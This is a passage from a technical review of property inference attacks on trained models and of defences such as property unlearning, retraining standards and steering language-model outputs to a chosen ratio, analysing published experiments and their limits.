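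The comparison with a retrained model comes from research on deleting records. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified set of records. They object that many papers score a language model by how rarely it produces the forbidden answer. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score on this measure, although a retrained model might still get some of those questions partly right.

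No such set of records exists for a ratio. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, 2024) point out that removal works on discrete items in a dataset before training, and cannot target patterns a model has learned across many of them. An owner can balance a dataset by removing some women's records or by replacing some of them with men's, and the resulting datasets differ in size, so the reference data need a fixed size as well as a fixed ratio, as with resampling before training.

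Training is random, so each candidate property leads to a whole distribution of possible models. Write $P_0$ and $P_1$ for the distributions of the edited model under the two candidates, and $Q$ for the distribution of models trained anew on the reference data. The retraining standard then requires

$$d(P_0, Q) \le \tau \quad \text{and} \quad d(P_1, Q) \le \tau$$

where $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. $P_0$ and $P_1$ are then at most $2\tau$ apart, which caps every attacker's advantage at $2\tau$. If $\tau$ is 0.05, nobody can be right more than 55% of the time. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, proved a similar result for the deletion of records, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence: a bound on the weights holds for anything an attacker might compute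 from the weights.

### Blank models and cheap edits

Resetting every weight to zero removes every property. All attackers fail, because the blank model is the same whatever the data were. As a claim about removal alone, then, the conjecture is false, and it needs a condition on utility. Golatkar and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own definition of forgetting, which any constant set of weights satisfies. Their remedy was to minimise a sum of two terms,

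$$\mathbb{E}[L] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{edited}} \,\|\, P_{\text{reference}}\big)$$

where $L$ is the edited model's error on the data it should still handle, and the divergence measures how far the edited model is from one that never saw the forgotten records. A larger $\lambda$ buys more forgetting at the price of accuracy. The retraining standard handles the blank model without an extra term, since nobody would mistake a blank model for a trained one.

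Requiring the model to stay useful is not enough, because the owner could meet that requirement and hide the ratio from everyone by resetting the weights and training again on 2,000 women and 2,000 men. Excluding this kind of retraining requires a limit on computing time that counts the preparation as well as the edit. With the hardware that Stock and colleagues used, training one Census model took about 8 seconds and unlearning took 3 to 15. But the unlearning needed a meta-classifier, which needed 4,000 shadow models, and training those one after another would take about nine hours. For the face images, at five minutes per model, it would have taken two weeks. Retraining is much faster for a single small model, so property unlearning saves time only if the owner can reuse the meta-classifier on many models.

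*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that truly removing knowledge often requires changing all of the model's parameters, which is hard to do in large models and can make the model less useful.

Even with both conditions, the strong form is false for some very simple models. In the earlier regression example, the fitted slope varied twice as much under one candidate as under the other, so an attacker who knew the true slope was right 66% of the time. For a line through the origin and 10,000 records, the two standard deviations are 0.017 and 0.009. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to the fitted slope, even the best possible attacker is right only about 50.3% of the time, and the model's mean squared error rises by at most 1.3%.

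Golatkar and colleagues' first example of forgetting is adding noise, but they warn that a large amount makes a deep network useless. The strong form of the conjecture can therefore only be a claim about neural networks with many weights, where a property may leave traces in many places. Stock and colleagues restrict it to neural networks.

### Wrong answers and neutral outputs

An edit can overshoot. After repeated unlearning, some of the attackers that Stock and colleagues tested confidently named the wrong property. The model still leaks the property in this case, because an attacker can reverse the answers, and an adaptive attacker would discover the reversal without being told. If an attacker names the wrong property 95% of the time under both candidates, the probability of the answer "1" is 0.05 when 1 is true and 0.95 when it is false, so the advantage is 0.9. An attacker who gives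 the same answer for every model is also often wrong, but has an advantage of zero because the answers don't depend on the secret.

A careless version of the retraining standard can fail for the same reason. Suppose an edit makes every model trained on 50% women look exactly like one trained on 33% women, and vice versa. Each edited model is indistinguishable from one trained on data with the other property, but anyone who knows about the swap can infer the original proportion. The reference distribution $Q$ must therefore be the same under both candidates. Golatkar and colleagues similarly require that the reference not depend on the data to be forgotten. Without this rule, an owner could leave the model unchanged, choose retraining on the full data as the reference, and claim that the data had been forgotten.

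Neutral outputs don't prove removal either. Suppose one hidden neuron responds only to women, and the edit sets its outgoing weights to zero. The outputs no longer depend on the neuron, but its incoming weights are still in the file. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes this argument formally for language models, about facts and hazardous knowledge rather than ratios. It divides the model into a backbone, which turns text into internal representations, and a decoder, which turns those into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can reduce the information about it in the outputs to nearly zero, but the information in the representations doesn't change, because it depends only on the backbone.

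In the opposite case, a change may make one named attacker fail and do nothing more. In a network with ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, an owner can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, so it loses no accuracy. Ganju et al. proposed such rescaling as a defence because it could disrupt a meta-classifier that takes the weights as input. But Suri and Evans note that it does nothing against black-box attacks, and that a white-box attacker could probably undo it by scaling every neuron to a standard size.

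### Properties the task needs

Suri and Evans observe that this kind of leak is hard to separate from the purpose of machine learning, which is to capture statistical properties of a distribution. Their examples include a spam filter trained on a company's emails. An attacker who learns just before the quarterly results that 80% of the emails have a negative tone, rather than the usual half, can guess that business is bad. A spam filter hardly needs that figure, but a model that estimates how likely each email is to be negative does, because accurate estimates have to average 80% on emails like those in the training set. This is the no-free-lunch situation that Hartmann and colleagues described.

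For properties of this second kind, the strong form is trivially true, because even a model trained from scratch to hide the property would lose accuracy. The interesting cases are those where retraining at a fixed ratio gives a model that is nearly as good. This also suggests measuring the edited model's loss of utility relative to the retrained model, to exclude the loss that any protection would cause.

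### What an edit can add

There is one general reason for optimism about editing. The data-processing inequality is a theorem of information theory which holds that computing on data cannot increase what the data reveal about something else. If $b$ is the secret property, $W$ the trained weights and $W'$ the edited weights, then

$$I(b; W') \le I(b; W)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. An attacker who holds the original model can run the edit on it, so anything they could learn from the edited model they could also have learned from the original. The edit may use random numbers and public data, provided that neither depends on the secret. Such an edit can destroy information about the training data but never add any.

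However, the inequality limits the best possible attacker, not every attacker. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an encrypted message. For someone with unlimited computing power, the encrypted text reveals as much as the plain text. For everyone else, it is nearly useless until it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing such as decryption creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

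An edit can do the same to weights. Sorting a network's neurons into a standard order would add no information about women and men, but it would make the pattern easier to find for a meta-classifier that reads the weights as a plain list. Stock and colleagues warn that changing a model too much can introduce additional leakage. In their experiments, the edit could not have added information about the secret, because they used the same meta-classifiers for editing whichever property a target model had, so the edit depended on the secret only through the weights. At most, it made the information easier for some attackers to read.

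The encryption example also shows how protection differs from removal. An edit might leave a property in the weights but make it too hard to extract for any attacker with a realistic amount of computing power. That would be generic protection without pruning, so the weak form could be false even if the strong form were true.

The inequality no longer applies if the owner uses the private data again during the edit, because the edit itself can then add information about the secret to the weights. Suppose an owner trains on 2,000 women and 2,000 men, so that the weights are independent of the original ratio. The owner then runs one more pass over the full dataset of 7,000 women and 3,000 men to gain some accuracy. The model may now reveal the original ratio, which it did not reveal before.

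Several defences use private information in this way. In *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (Naidu, 2026), a model trained on men is trained further on women, and vice versa, so the choice of new data depends on the secret. Property unlearning can have the same problem in practice, since Stock and colleagues suggest that owners build the meta-classifier from their own training data. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the model, texts it generates and a public target ratio. A defence that uses the private data may still work, but the owner has to show by other means that it adds no new leak.

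### The conjecture, stated exactly

The statement concerns a neural network of the kind people use, and a property with two candidate values. Some attacker can detect the property in the unedited model with a large advantage. A model trained anew on reference data, with a ratio and size that do not depend on the secret, does the task nearly as well as the original. Call the reference model $W_t$. An edit $E$ succeeds if it meets three conditions:

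$$\max_{A}\, \mathrm{Adv}(A, E) \le \alpha, \qquad U(E(W)) \ge U(W_t) - \eta, \qquad C(E) \le \kappa\, C(W_t)$$

The first condition covers every attacker $A$ who holds the edited weights and knows how the edit works. In the second, $U$ is accuracy on the same test data. In the third, $C$ is the amount of computation, including that used for any shadow models the edit requires. Stock and colleagues give no thresholds, but reasonable ones would be an advantage of 0.1, a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, and a tenth of the computation needed for retraining.

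The strong form of the conjecture is that no edit meets all three conditions, even one that may use the private data. The weak form is that when an edit within the same limits on utility and cost makes a chosen set of attackers fail, another attacker with realistic computing power can still have an advantage above $\alpha$.

A single edit proven to meet the three conditions for one such network and property would refute the strong form. No number of failed attacks would refute it, because the next attack might succeed. Refuting the weak form would take a proof that success against the chosen attackers carries over to every other attacker with realistic computing power.

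## Property unlearning: the experiments behind the conjecture

The conjecture rests on experiments with a single editing method, property unlearning. Its inventors, Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, first described it in *Property Unlearning* (2022) as "unexceptionally effective" on all 16,000 models they had tried. But they had tested each edited model only against the attacker they had used to edit it, and they began to doubt the method when they tried other attackers.

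### How the edit works

The owner first trains a meta-classifier, as a white-box attacker would. Because the owner has the training data, the meta-classifier can reach more than 99% accuracy. Unlike in ordinary training, the owner then keeps the meta-classifier fixed and changes its input, which is the list of weights of the model to be protected.

Suppose the meta-classifier gives the two candidates probabilities of 0.923 and 0.077. The owner wants 0.5 and 0.5, or $1/k$ each if there are $k$ candidates. The distance still to go is

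$$u = \max_i \left| Y_i - \tfrac{1}{k} \right|$$

where $Y_i$ is the probability for candidate $i$. In the example, $u$ is 0.423. The algorithm repeats three steps until $u$ is close to zero.

1. Calculate the gradient: for every weight of the target model, how a small change in it would move the probabilities towards $1/k$.
2. Change all the weights a little in that direction. A number called the learning rate sets how much.
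3. Run the meta-classifier on the new weights. If $u$ has fallen, keep the change. Otherwise undo it, halve the learning rate and try again.

This usually took between 2 and 20 rounds.

The loop does not check whether the model can still do its own task. Stock and colleagues relied on small changes to preserve accuracy, so they refined the method. With a high learning rate, the probability of the true property could swing from 0.7 to 0.35, then to 0.6, 0.45 and finally 0.51. The algorithm accepts every step because each brings the probability closer to one half, but the swings needlessly damage the weights. The refined version keeps the probability on the same side of one half until it is near the target, for example moving it from 0.7 through 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55 to 0.51.

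Two other problems needed special treatment. First, when the meta-classifier's output was a probability of exactly 1, the gradient was zero and there was no direction to follow. Stock and colleagues reversed the sign of a random 0.2% of the weights until the probability fell below 1, which usually reduced task accuracy by less than 2 to 4 points. Second, the convolutional networks used for the face images contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing between other layers. Changing every number in those layers immediately cut accuracy to about 50%, which is chance level on a task with two answers, so the team changed only two of the four numbers per neuron.

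### One attacker defeated

The first experiment used three datasets, with 2,000 target models for each. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the attacker had to tell whether the training images were clean or had random noise added. For UTKFace, a set of 23,000 face photographs, the models recognised gender, and the attacker had to tell whether the training images showed only White people or only people of other ethnicities. For Census, the attacker had to tell whether the training data contained 50% or 33% women, as described earlier.

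| Training data | Candidate properties | Attack accuracy before the edit | Task accuracy, first candidate, before and after | Task accuracy, second candidate, before and after | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | clean or noisy images | 100% | 94.6%, 94.2% | 88.3%, 87.5% | 0.6 points |
| Census | 50% or 33% women | 99.3% | 84.8%, 84.7% | 84.6%, 84.3% | 0.2 points |
| UTKFace | all White or none | 99.8% | 88.2%, 86.9% | 87.9%, 87.8% | 0.8 points |

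After the edit, the meta-classifier's outputs clustered around 0.5 on all three datasets. Some models lost much more accuracy than average. Stock and colleagues suggest that the owner of such a model train a new one and try the edit again, although avoiding retraining is part of the reason for editing.

Property unlearning makes the attacker less confident, but not necessarily less accurate. The refined algorithm approaches one half from the side where it started, so the probability of "clean" might end at 0.51 for a model trained on clean digits and at 0.49 for one trained on noisy digits. Anyone who picked the larger probability would then still be right every time. Stock and colleagues report the outputs after the edit, but not how often the larger one was still correct.

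A much simpler attack may also work on the digit models after the edit. Models trained on clean images were 6.3 points more accurate than models trained on noisy ones before the edit, and 6.7 points more accurate after it. If both groups were tested on the same images, and accuracy varied little within each group, an attacker could tell them apart by measuring accuracy alone, as in the threshold test of Suri and Evans. *Property Unlearning* argues that a defence against white-box attackers also works against the weaker black-box ones. That would follow if the defence stopped every white-box attacker, but in this experiment it had stopped one meta-classifier, which did not use the model's outputs.

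There was already a hint of trouble in an experiment on removing two properties. Stock and colleagues trained face models either on mostly older White people or on mostly younger people of other ethnicities. They then edited each model against an age attacker and a race attacker in turn. Both edits succeeded by the usual measure, at an average cost of 0.9 points when age came first and 1.7 points when race came first. (The race attacker was completely certain about 293 of the 2,000 models for older White people, so these needed the random sign changes.)

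Editing the model against the age attacker also made the race attacker less accurate on the younger, non-White group, raising its average output from 0.2 to 0.47, where 0 would have been correct. The race attacker still did remarkably well on the older White group. Stock and colleagues conclude that unlearning one property doesn't reliably remove another. But age and race went together in these datasets, so anyone with a race attacker could still infer the age group of the people in the photographs, which the edit had hidden from the age attacker.

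### Fifteen edits and five new attackers

The second experiment tested the method against attack models that had not been used in the unlearning. Stock and colleagues trained 20 of these meta-classifiers, all of the same design, to detect noise in the MNIST training data. They set five aside for testing and edited each of 200 target models against the other 15, one after another, in a separate random order for each model. They did this four times, setting aside a different five each time, so that each meta-classifier was used for testing once. The five test meta-classifiers had been trained on different shadow models from the other 15.

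After one edit, the testers were still right about most models. After about ten edits, their average output approached 0.5 for both clean and noisy training data. Judged by that average alone, the method would appear to work if the owner repeats it often enough.

The results for individual testers were very different. Most did not have a median output near 0.5 even after fifteen edits. Some still predicted the right property for nearly all 200 models with high confidence. The outputs of others had moved past 0.5, and these testers predicted the wrong property with high confidence.

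Very different sets of attackers can produce an average near 0.5, so that average is not very informative. The table shows three pairs of hypothetical attackers, where an output of 0 means "clean" and 1 means "noisy".

| The two attackers | Outputs for clean training data | Outputs for noisy training data | Average | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both undecided | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
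| Each always gives the same answer | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One always right, one always wrong | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Only the last pair can learn anything from the model. The conference paper's plots of individual testers cover only the models trained on clean digits, where the second and third pairs look the same. A tester that answered "clean" for every edited model would look perfect in these plots despite having no advantage. The failure after one edit is well established, since the testers were mostly right about both groups. The failure after fifteen is probable, because Stock and colleagues write that some attackers could still infer the original properties of all the target models, but the published plots don't prove it.

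The experiment favoured the defence in one respect, because the meta-classifiers used to test it had been trained only on unedited shadow models. An adaptive attacker would build some meta-classifiers, use them to edit the shadow models, and train a new meta-classifier on the results. The new meta-classifier could learn to detect whatever the edits leave behind, including traces of the editing itself. Stock and colleagues raised the possibility of such traces in *Property Unlearning* and left it to future work.

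The conference paper also doesn't give the task accuracy of the models after fifteen edits. If each edit lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, as a single edit did, the total loss would be 9 points, although the later edits probably changed the models less. The missing figure matters because the strong form of the conjecture is about this loss.

### What the attackers look at

To find out why the edits did not carry over, Stock and colleagues examined which weights the attackers relied on. They applied LIME, which varies a classifier's inputs and ranks them by how much they affect its output, to two meta-classifiers trained to detect the same noise. The inputs were the 101,770 weights and biases of one MNIST model. In the resulting heat maps, some weights were about equally important to both meta-classifiers, but many were important to only one.

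This small test compared two attackers on one model, and the published maps show only the first 784 weights, less than 1% of the total. It also had no control to show how much two maps of the same attacker differ when the random seed changes. LIME relies on random variations, so its rankings could be noisy with so many inputs.

Stock's doctoral dissertation, *Challenges and Solutions for the Protection of Training Data* (2025), returned to the question because of another problem, that the meta-classifiers are built to ignore the order of neurons in a layer, which a map of individual weights doesn't take into account. Stock therefore compared only the overall distribution of importance values in the first layer, and added a second tool, integrated gradients, which sums a classifier's gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. The two attackers' distributions differed. With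 integrated gradients, one attacker's values were about seven times as spread out as the other's, and after rescaling to run from 0 to 1, their averages were 0.61 and 0.40. With LIME, the rescaled averages were much closer, at 0.54 and 0.49.

Stock takes this as further evidence that the two attackers use different parts of the model, but this evidence is weaker than the original maps. Both attackers examined the same model, with its neurons in the same order, so comparing the attackers weight by weight was possible and would have been more direct. Discarding the positions makes the result ambiguous, because an attacker that used the same weights but reacted seven times as strongly would also have values seven times as spread out. Rescaling removes that difference, but then the averages depend heavily on the two most extreme weights.

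The other diagnostic test examined how strong a trace a property leaves in the weights. Stock and colleagues used t-SNE, which maps complicated data so that similar items end up close together. They gave it the weights of 2,000 shadow models per dataset, half with each property, without labels. On the MNIST map, models trained on clean images lay near the centre and the others mostly farther out. An attacker who guessed from the distance to the centre would be right 86.7% of the time for the MNIST models and 72.0% for the face models. The map did not separate the Census models at all.

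Stock and colleagues stress that this simple attack needs no training on shadow models. The attacker would still need shadow models to draw the map, and would have to know the properties of some of them to place the boundary. But it is striking that such large differences are visible without any search for them.

The pattern suggests a simple explanation for the digits. In MNIST, the pixels at the edge of the image are nearly always black, so their input value is zero. A weight never changes during training if its input is always zero. Noise makes those inputs non-zero, so their weights change. Models trained on noisy images therefore probably differ from the rest in the overall size of many weights. That difference would show up on a t-SNE map even though every model has its neurons in a different order. It would also be specific to noise, and changing the share of women in a census would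 not produce it.

Census is the only one of the three datasets where the property was a realistic ratio. In the other two, the property affected every image in the training set. Census is also the only one where t-SNE did not reveal the property, although the meta-classifier was right 99.3% of the time. Stock and colleagues suggest that the property may have had less effect on the weights, or that tabular data may behave differently, but they leave the question open.

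### From the experiments to the conjecture

Stock and colleagues conclude that properties are "ubiquitous" in the weights of a trained network. Their reasoning can be set out in four steps.

1. An edit that defeats one meta-classifier leaves others working.
2. The others still work because they rely on different weights.
3. The property has therefore left traces throughout the network.
4. Removing all of these traces would make the network much worse at its task.

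If all four are true in general, the strong form of the conjecture follows. The weak form follows from the first alone, if the first also holds for other methods of editing.

The evidence that edits fail to carry over to other attackers is good, but it comes from one dataset, one property and one small network with a single hidden layer. All 20 attackers had the same design, which strengthens the result, since the edits would presumably have affected attackers of a different design even less. The effect of network size is harder to predict, because a larger network has more places where a trace of the property could survive but also more freedom to change without losing accuracy.

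The move from "other attackers still work" to "they rely on different weights" is less secure, because there is another explanation. Property unlearning resembles the usual way of making an adversarial example, with a model's weights in place of a picture. Such examples often exploit accidents of the particular classifier they were made for. Suppose the property leaves only one trace in the weights $W$, a number $s(W)$ that is high for noisy training data and low for clean data. Every meta-classifier learns to use it, but meta-classifier $j$ also acquires accidental sensitivities $q_j(W)$, which are close to zero for any normally trained model. Its score is

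$$f_j(W) = s(W) + q_j(W)$$

The gradient points in the direction that changes the score fastest. If the score is more sensitive to the accidental part, $q_j$, the edit will change $q_j$ and hardly touch $s$. Meta-classifier $j$ will then be undecided, while another with a different accidental part will respond to $s$ as before. Their LIME maps would probably differ too. The experiments could therefore have turned out much as they did even if the property were stored in one place, where a better edit could remove it.

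Suri and Evans provide some independent evidence on where networks store properties. They trained meta-classifiers on selected layers of networks trained on celebrity photos. When the property was the share of women in the training data, the convolutional layers alone gave a leak equivalent to 0.24 records, compared with 0.32 for the whole network and 0.05 for the fully connected layers alone. When it was the share of older people, the fully connected layers alone gave 0.12, while the convolutional layers alone and the whole network each gave about 0.07.

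These leaks are tiny, so the comparison is rough, but it does suggest that a property can be read from more than one part of a network, as the conjecture requires. However, Suri and Evans found overall that one or a few layers contain most of the information, so "ubiquitous" seems too strong a word. An owner who knew which layers those were could concentrate the edit there.

The experiments do not test the last step of the argument, that removing widespread traces would greatly reduce accuracy. A trace can be widespread and still be harmless to remove. For example, the weights attached to the black edges of MNIST images multiply zeros on clean digits, so the owner could replace them with new random numbers without changing any answers on those digits. Hiding a ratio also does not generally conflict with doing the task well, since resampling before training showed that good weights can hide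 a ratio. The difficulty is reaching such weights from a finished model without training a new one.

Using noise as the test property makes this harder to judge, because noisy training data made the digit models less accurate. To hide the noise from an attacker who measures accuracy, an edit would have to improve the worse models or make the better ones worse. Any loss of accuracy in that case would be due to the property Stock and colleagues chose, and we could learn little from it about ratios.

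The procedure was also a weak representative of what editing could do. Each of the fifteen edits considered only one attacker, so a later edit could restore what an earlier one had removed. A stronger version would treat all fifteen together and include the model's own error $L$:

$$\min_W \; L(W) + \lambda \max_j \left| f_j(W) - \tfrac{1}{2} \right|$$

Here $f_j(W)$ is the probability that attacker $j$ assigns to one of two candidates, and $\lambda$ sets the weight on privacy. The owner could then train new attackers on the edited models, add them to the list and repeat. This might also fail, since it would need far more computation than the original method and might not stop an attacker with a different design. But the failure of fifteen separate edits doesn't show that this method would fail.

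The experiments do suggest that when a method uses a fixed attacker as its guide, success against that attacker is weak evidence of success against another, even one with the same design and goal. This makes the weak form of the conjecture plausible for similar methods too.

### Whose data the attackers learned from

A separate problem is that the initial attack accuracies may be inflated if the target and shadow models shared records. Stock writes that their training data did not overlap.

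The numbers that Stock and colleagues give for the face images are hard to reconcile with separate data for the shadow models and the target models. Each candidate had an auxiliary dataset of 10,000 images. Separate datasets of that size for both groups of models would take 40,000 images, and UTKFace has about 23,000. Either the two groups shared images or each model trained on fewer than 10,000. For Census, the two candidates need 7,500 and 5,000 women. Providing these for both groups without repeating anyone would take 25,000 women, but the dataset has only about 16,000. The two groups could still have separate data if, within each group, the datasets for the two candidates drew on the same women.

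A problem remains even with no overlap between the attacker's and owner's data, because all 2,000 shadow models for a candidate were trained on the same auxiliary dataset. The meta-classifier therefore learned to distinguish one particular set of 15,000 people from another, and those sets differ in many ways besides the number of women, probably including the share of high earners. Suri and Evans's stricter rules, which require randomly drawn datasets and matched labels, were meant to prevent this.

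Under those rules, a meta-classifier was right only 62% of the time on Census, even though the gap in the share of women was wider. The rules may not explain the whole difference from 99.3%, because Suri and Evans also trained their Census models on 3,200 records instead of 15,000 and used a deeper network.

The inflated figures also create a problem for the conjecture. Two fixed datasets differ in many small ways, and different attackers could detect different ones. An edit that worked against one attacker would then fail against another, and the property would appear to be everywhere, even though the attackers were detecting separate things. This is less of a concern for the fifteen-edit experiment, because noise in every image is a large and genuine difference. But because of it, the experiment can't simply be extended to ratios. Stock and colleagues did not run it on Census, where the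 attackers would have had to detect the kind of property that owners most often want to hide.

### Putting the attacker into training

Stock, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Property Inference as a Regression Problem*, later moved the attacker from the end of the process into training itself. This attacker was a black-box one. It sent a fixed set of inputs to the model and estimated the ratio from the answers, on a continuous scale. To prepare it, they trained 200 shadow models for each of nine ratios, from 0.1 to 0.9. They then trained the protected models to minimise

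$$\ell = (1-\lambda)\,(y - \hat{y})^2 + \lambda\,(t - a)^2$$

averaged over the training data. Here $y$ is the correct label, $\hat{y}$ the model's prediction, $a$ the attacker's estimate of the ratio and $t$ a decoy value, which was 0.5 in the experiments. Unlike property unlearning, this method balances privacy against the task at every step.

They measured the attacker's success with $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the true ratios that the attacker's estimates account for. A perfect attacker scores 1, and one who always gives the average ratio scores 0. The defence reduced the attacker's $R^2$ from 0.63 to 0.07 and lowered the models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The paper states that, unlike earlier methods, this one protects against a whole class of attackers.

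Stock tested that statement with five new attackers, each trained on its own shadow models. Their $R^2$ fell from 0.58 to 0.30 on UTKFace and from 0.64 to 0.32 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The $R^2$ of the attacker used in training had dropped to 0.07 on both datasets. Only about half of the protection carried over to the new attackers, so the earlier statement was too optimistic.

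Even these figures may overstate the protection, because $R^2$ penalises estimates that are on the wrong scale. Suppose the defence merely squeezes an attacker's estimates towards 0.5, so that each is only a fraction $c$ of its proper distance away. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - (1-c)^2$$

With $c = 0.16$, the estimates range only from 0.44 to 0.56 and $R^2$ is about 0.3, yet they still put all the models in the right order. An attacker who knew about the defence could rescale the estimates and recover the true ratios. In Stock's results, however, the estimates for each ratio were about as scattered as before the defence, so rescaling would also magnify the errors and recover only some of the information.

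This defence is outside the scope of the conjecture because it acts during training. It does show that a defence can transfer better than property unlearning did, perhaps because an attacker who sees only the model's answers has less information than one who sees every weight. But the attacker stayed fixed throughout training, as it had during property unlearning. A full min-max version would retrain the attacker after each change to the model, so that the model could not succeed just by exploiting one attacker's weaknesses.

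## Steering a language model's outputs to a chosen ratio

Property unlearning edits a model until an attacker who reads its weights can't decide whether the training data had a given property. If the model generates text, attackers have an easier method, which is to request thousands of samples and count how many show the property. Huang and colleagues therefore tried to protect trained language models by changing their outputs so that the property appears at a ratio the owner chooses. Their models have about seven billion weights, compared with about a hundred thousand in the digit models of Stock and colleagues.

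### Counting patients and counting words

The same four researchers had first studied the attacks in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* They built a benchmark, PropInfer, from ChatDoctor, a collection of written exchanges in which patients describe symptoms and doctors reply. The main confidential property is the share of female patients. The language model GPT-4o labelled the patient's sex in 29,791 exchanges, and its labels matched human judgement in all 100 cases they checked by hand. The researchers then fine-tuned existing language models, that is, trained them further on new data. Each fine-tuning set had 6,500 exchanges, with 30%, 50% or 70% female patients, and they made three sets for each ratio.

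In the first attack, the attacker gives the model an opening line such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and the model generates a description of a fictional patient. The attacker repeats this many times, labels each patient as female or male, discards the unclear cases and calculates the share of women. The researchers used three opening lines with 2,000 samples each, but for one model 500 samples were enough to bring the average error below two percentage points. Asking the model directly for the share of women in its training data works badly. LLaMA-1's answers were wrong by 15 points on average, compared with 13.3 points for always guessing one half.

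The second attack uses shadow models and word frequencies.

1. The attacker fine-tunes five or six shadow models for each of seven ratios, from 20% to 80% women.
2. Each shadow model generates about 100,000 texts per opening line, and the attacker calculates the share of texts that contain each word.
3. A standard selection method picks the words whose frequencies best predict the ratio. For one model these included "his", "her" and "female".
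4. The attacker trains a meta-model to estimate the ratio from the frequencies of those words, and applies it to the target model's texts.

This attack needs similar data and knowledge of how the owner fine-tuned the model, but no access to the weights.

### Answers only or the whole exchange

How much a model leaks depends heavily on which part of each exchange it learns to produce. Write $I$ for a fixed instruction, $x$ for the patient's message and $y$ for the doctor's reply, and let $f$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token, a word or piece of a word. In answers-only fine-tuning, the model minimises

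$$-\sum_{i} \log f(y_i \mid I, x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

so it learns to reply to patients but gets no practice in writing their messages. In full-text fine-tuning, it minimises the same kind of sum over every token of the instruction, message and reply:

$$-\sum_{i} \log f(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

An owner would use the first for a chatbot that plays the doctor, and the second for a tool that completes either side of the conversation.

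The table gives the average error for the share of women, in percentage points, over the three true ratios. Guessing one half gives 13.3.

| Original model | Counting, full text | Word frequencies, full text | Counting, answers only | Word frequencies, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 17.8 | 8.5 |
| Pythia | 3.8 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 14.5 | 8.8 |

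Counting is the simplest and most effective attack after full-text fine-tuning, but it is worse than guessing after answers-only fine-tuning. The patient's sex appears mostly in the patient's message, which an answers-only model generates largely from what it learned before fine-tuning. Of the patients the original LLaMA-1 generated, 64% were female. After answers-only fine-tuning on data with 30% women, the share was still about 66%.

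Word frequencies work better in this case because some of the difference appears in the replies. The selected words for LLaMA-1 included "ovaries" and "spotting", but their correlations with the true ratio were around 0.8, compared with about 0.95 for the best words after full-text fine-tuning. The attack also depends more on knowing the original model. When the attacker built shadow models from Llama-3 to attack a LLaMA-1 model, the error at a true ratio of 30% rose from 6.9 to 20.2 points, no better than guessing one half. After full-text fine-tuning, using the wrong original model made little difference.

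Diagnoses leak in both modes because patients and doctors both mention them. In data where 12.7% of patients had digestive disorders, the estimate from counting was off by 1.8 percentage points for Llama-3 in either mode, and by 4.6 points before fine-tuning. Childbirth was harder to estimate. The original Llama-3 almost never wrote about it, perhaps because of safety training, and even after full-text fine-tuning the estimate was 4.6 points off the true 10.6%.

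### Two ways to move the ratio

Researchers had already steered language models towards a chosen ratio to make them fairer. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020), only 7.4% of the biographies a model wrote were about women. With a target of 50%, the paper's method raised that share to 35.6%. Huang and colleagues apply the idea to secrecy, with two methods that developers commonly use to make language models helpful and safe.

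The first is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred ($y^+$) and one rejected ($y^-$). The owner generates texts from the finished model and compares their ratio with the target. If 70% of the invented patients are women and the target is 50%, every pair has a male patient as the preferred text and a female patient as the rejected one. Training then minimises the average of

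$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $x$ is now the opening line, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as male patients become more likely, relative to the original model, and female patients less likely. Nothing in the formula stops this at 50%. The researchers tried various settings and kept the version whose ratio came closest to the target.

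The second method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), measures the ratio again at every step. The model generates a group of texts, each text $o$ gets a label $P(o)$ of 1 for a woman or 0 for a man, and the share of women in the group is $r$. With a target $r_t$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, the reward is

$$R(o) = \begin{cases} P(o) & \text{if } r < r_t - \epsilon \\ 1 - P(o) & \text{if } r > r_t + \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

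For example, a group of 500 texts might contain 350 about women and 150 about men, a ratio of 0.7. If the target is 0.5 with a tolerance of 0.03, this ratio is above the upper limit of 0.53, so each text about a man gets a reward of 1 and each text about a woman gets 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, 0.3, and divides by its standard deviation, $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.458$. A text about a man scores (1 − 0.3)/0.458 = +1.53, and a text about a woman scores (0 − 0.3)/0.458 = −0.65. The update makes texts with positive scores more likely and texts with negative scores less likely. If it goes too far and the next group has a ratio of 0.45, texts about women get 1 and texts about men get 0. Once the ratio is between 0.47 and 0.53, all rewards are zero and training ends.

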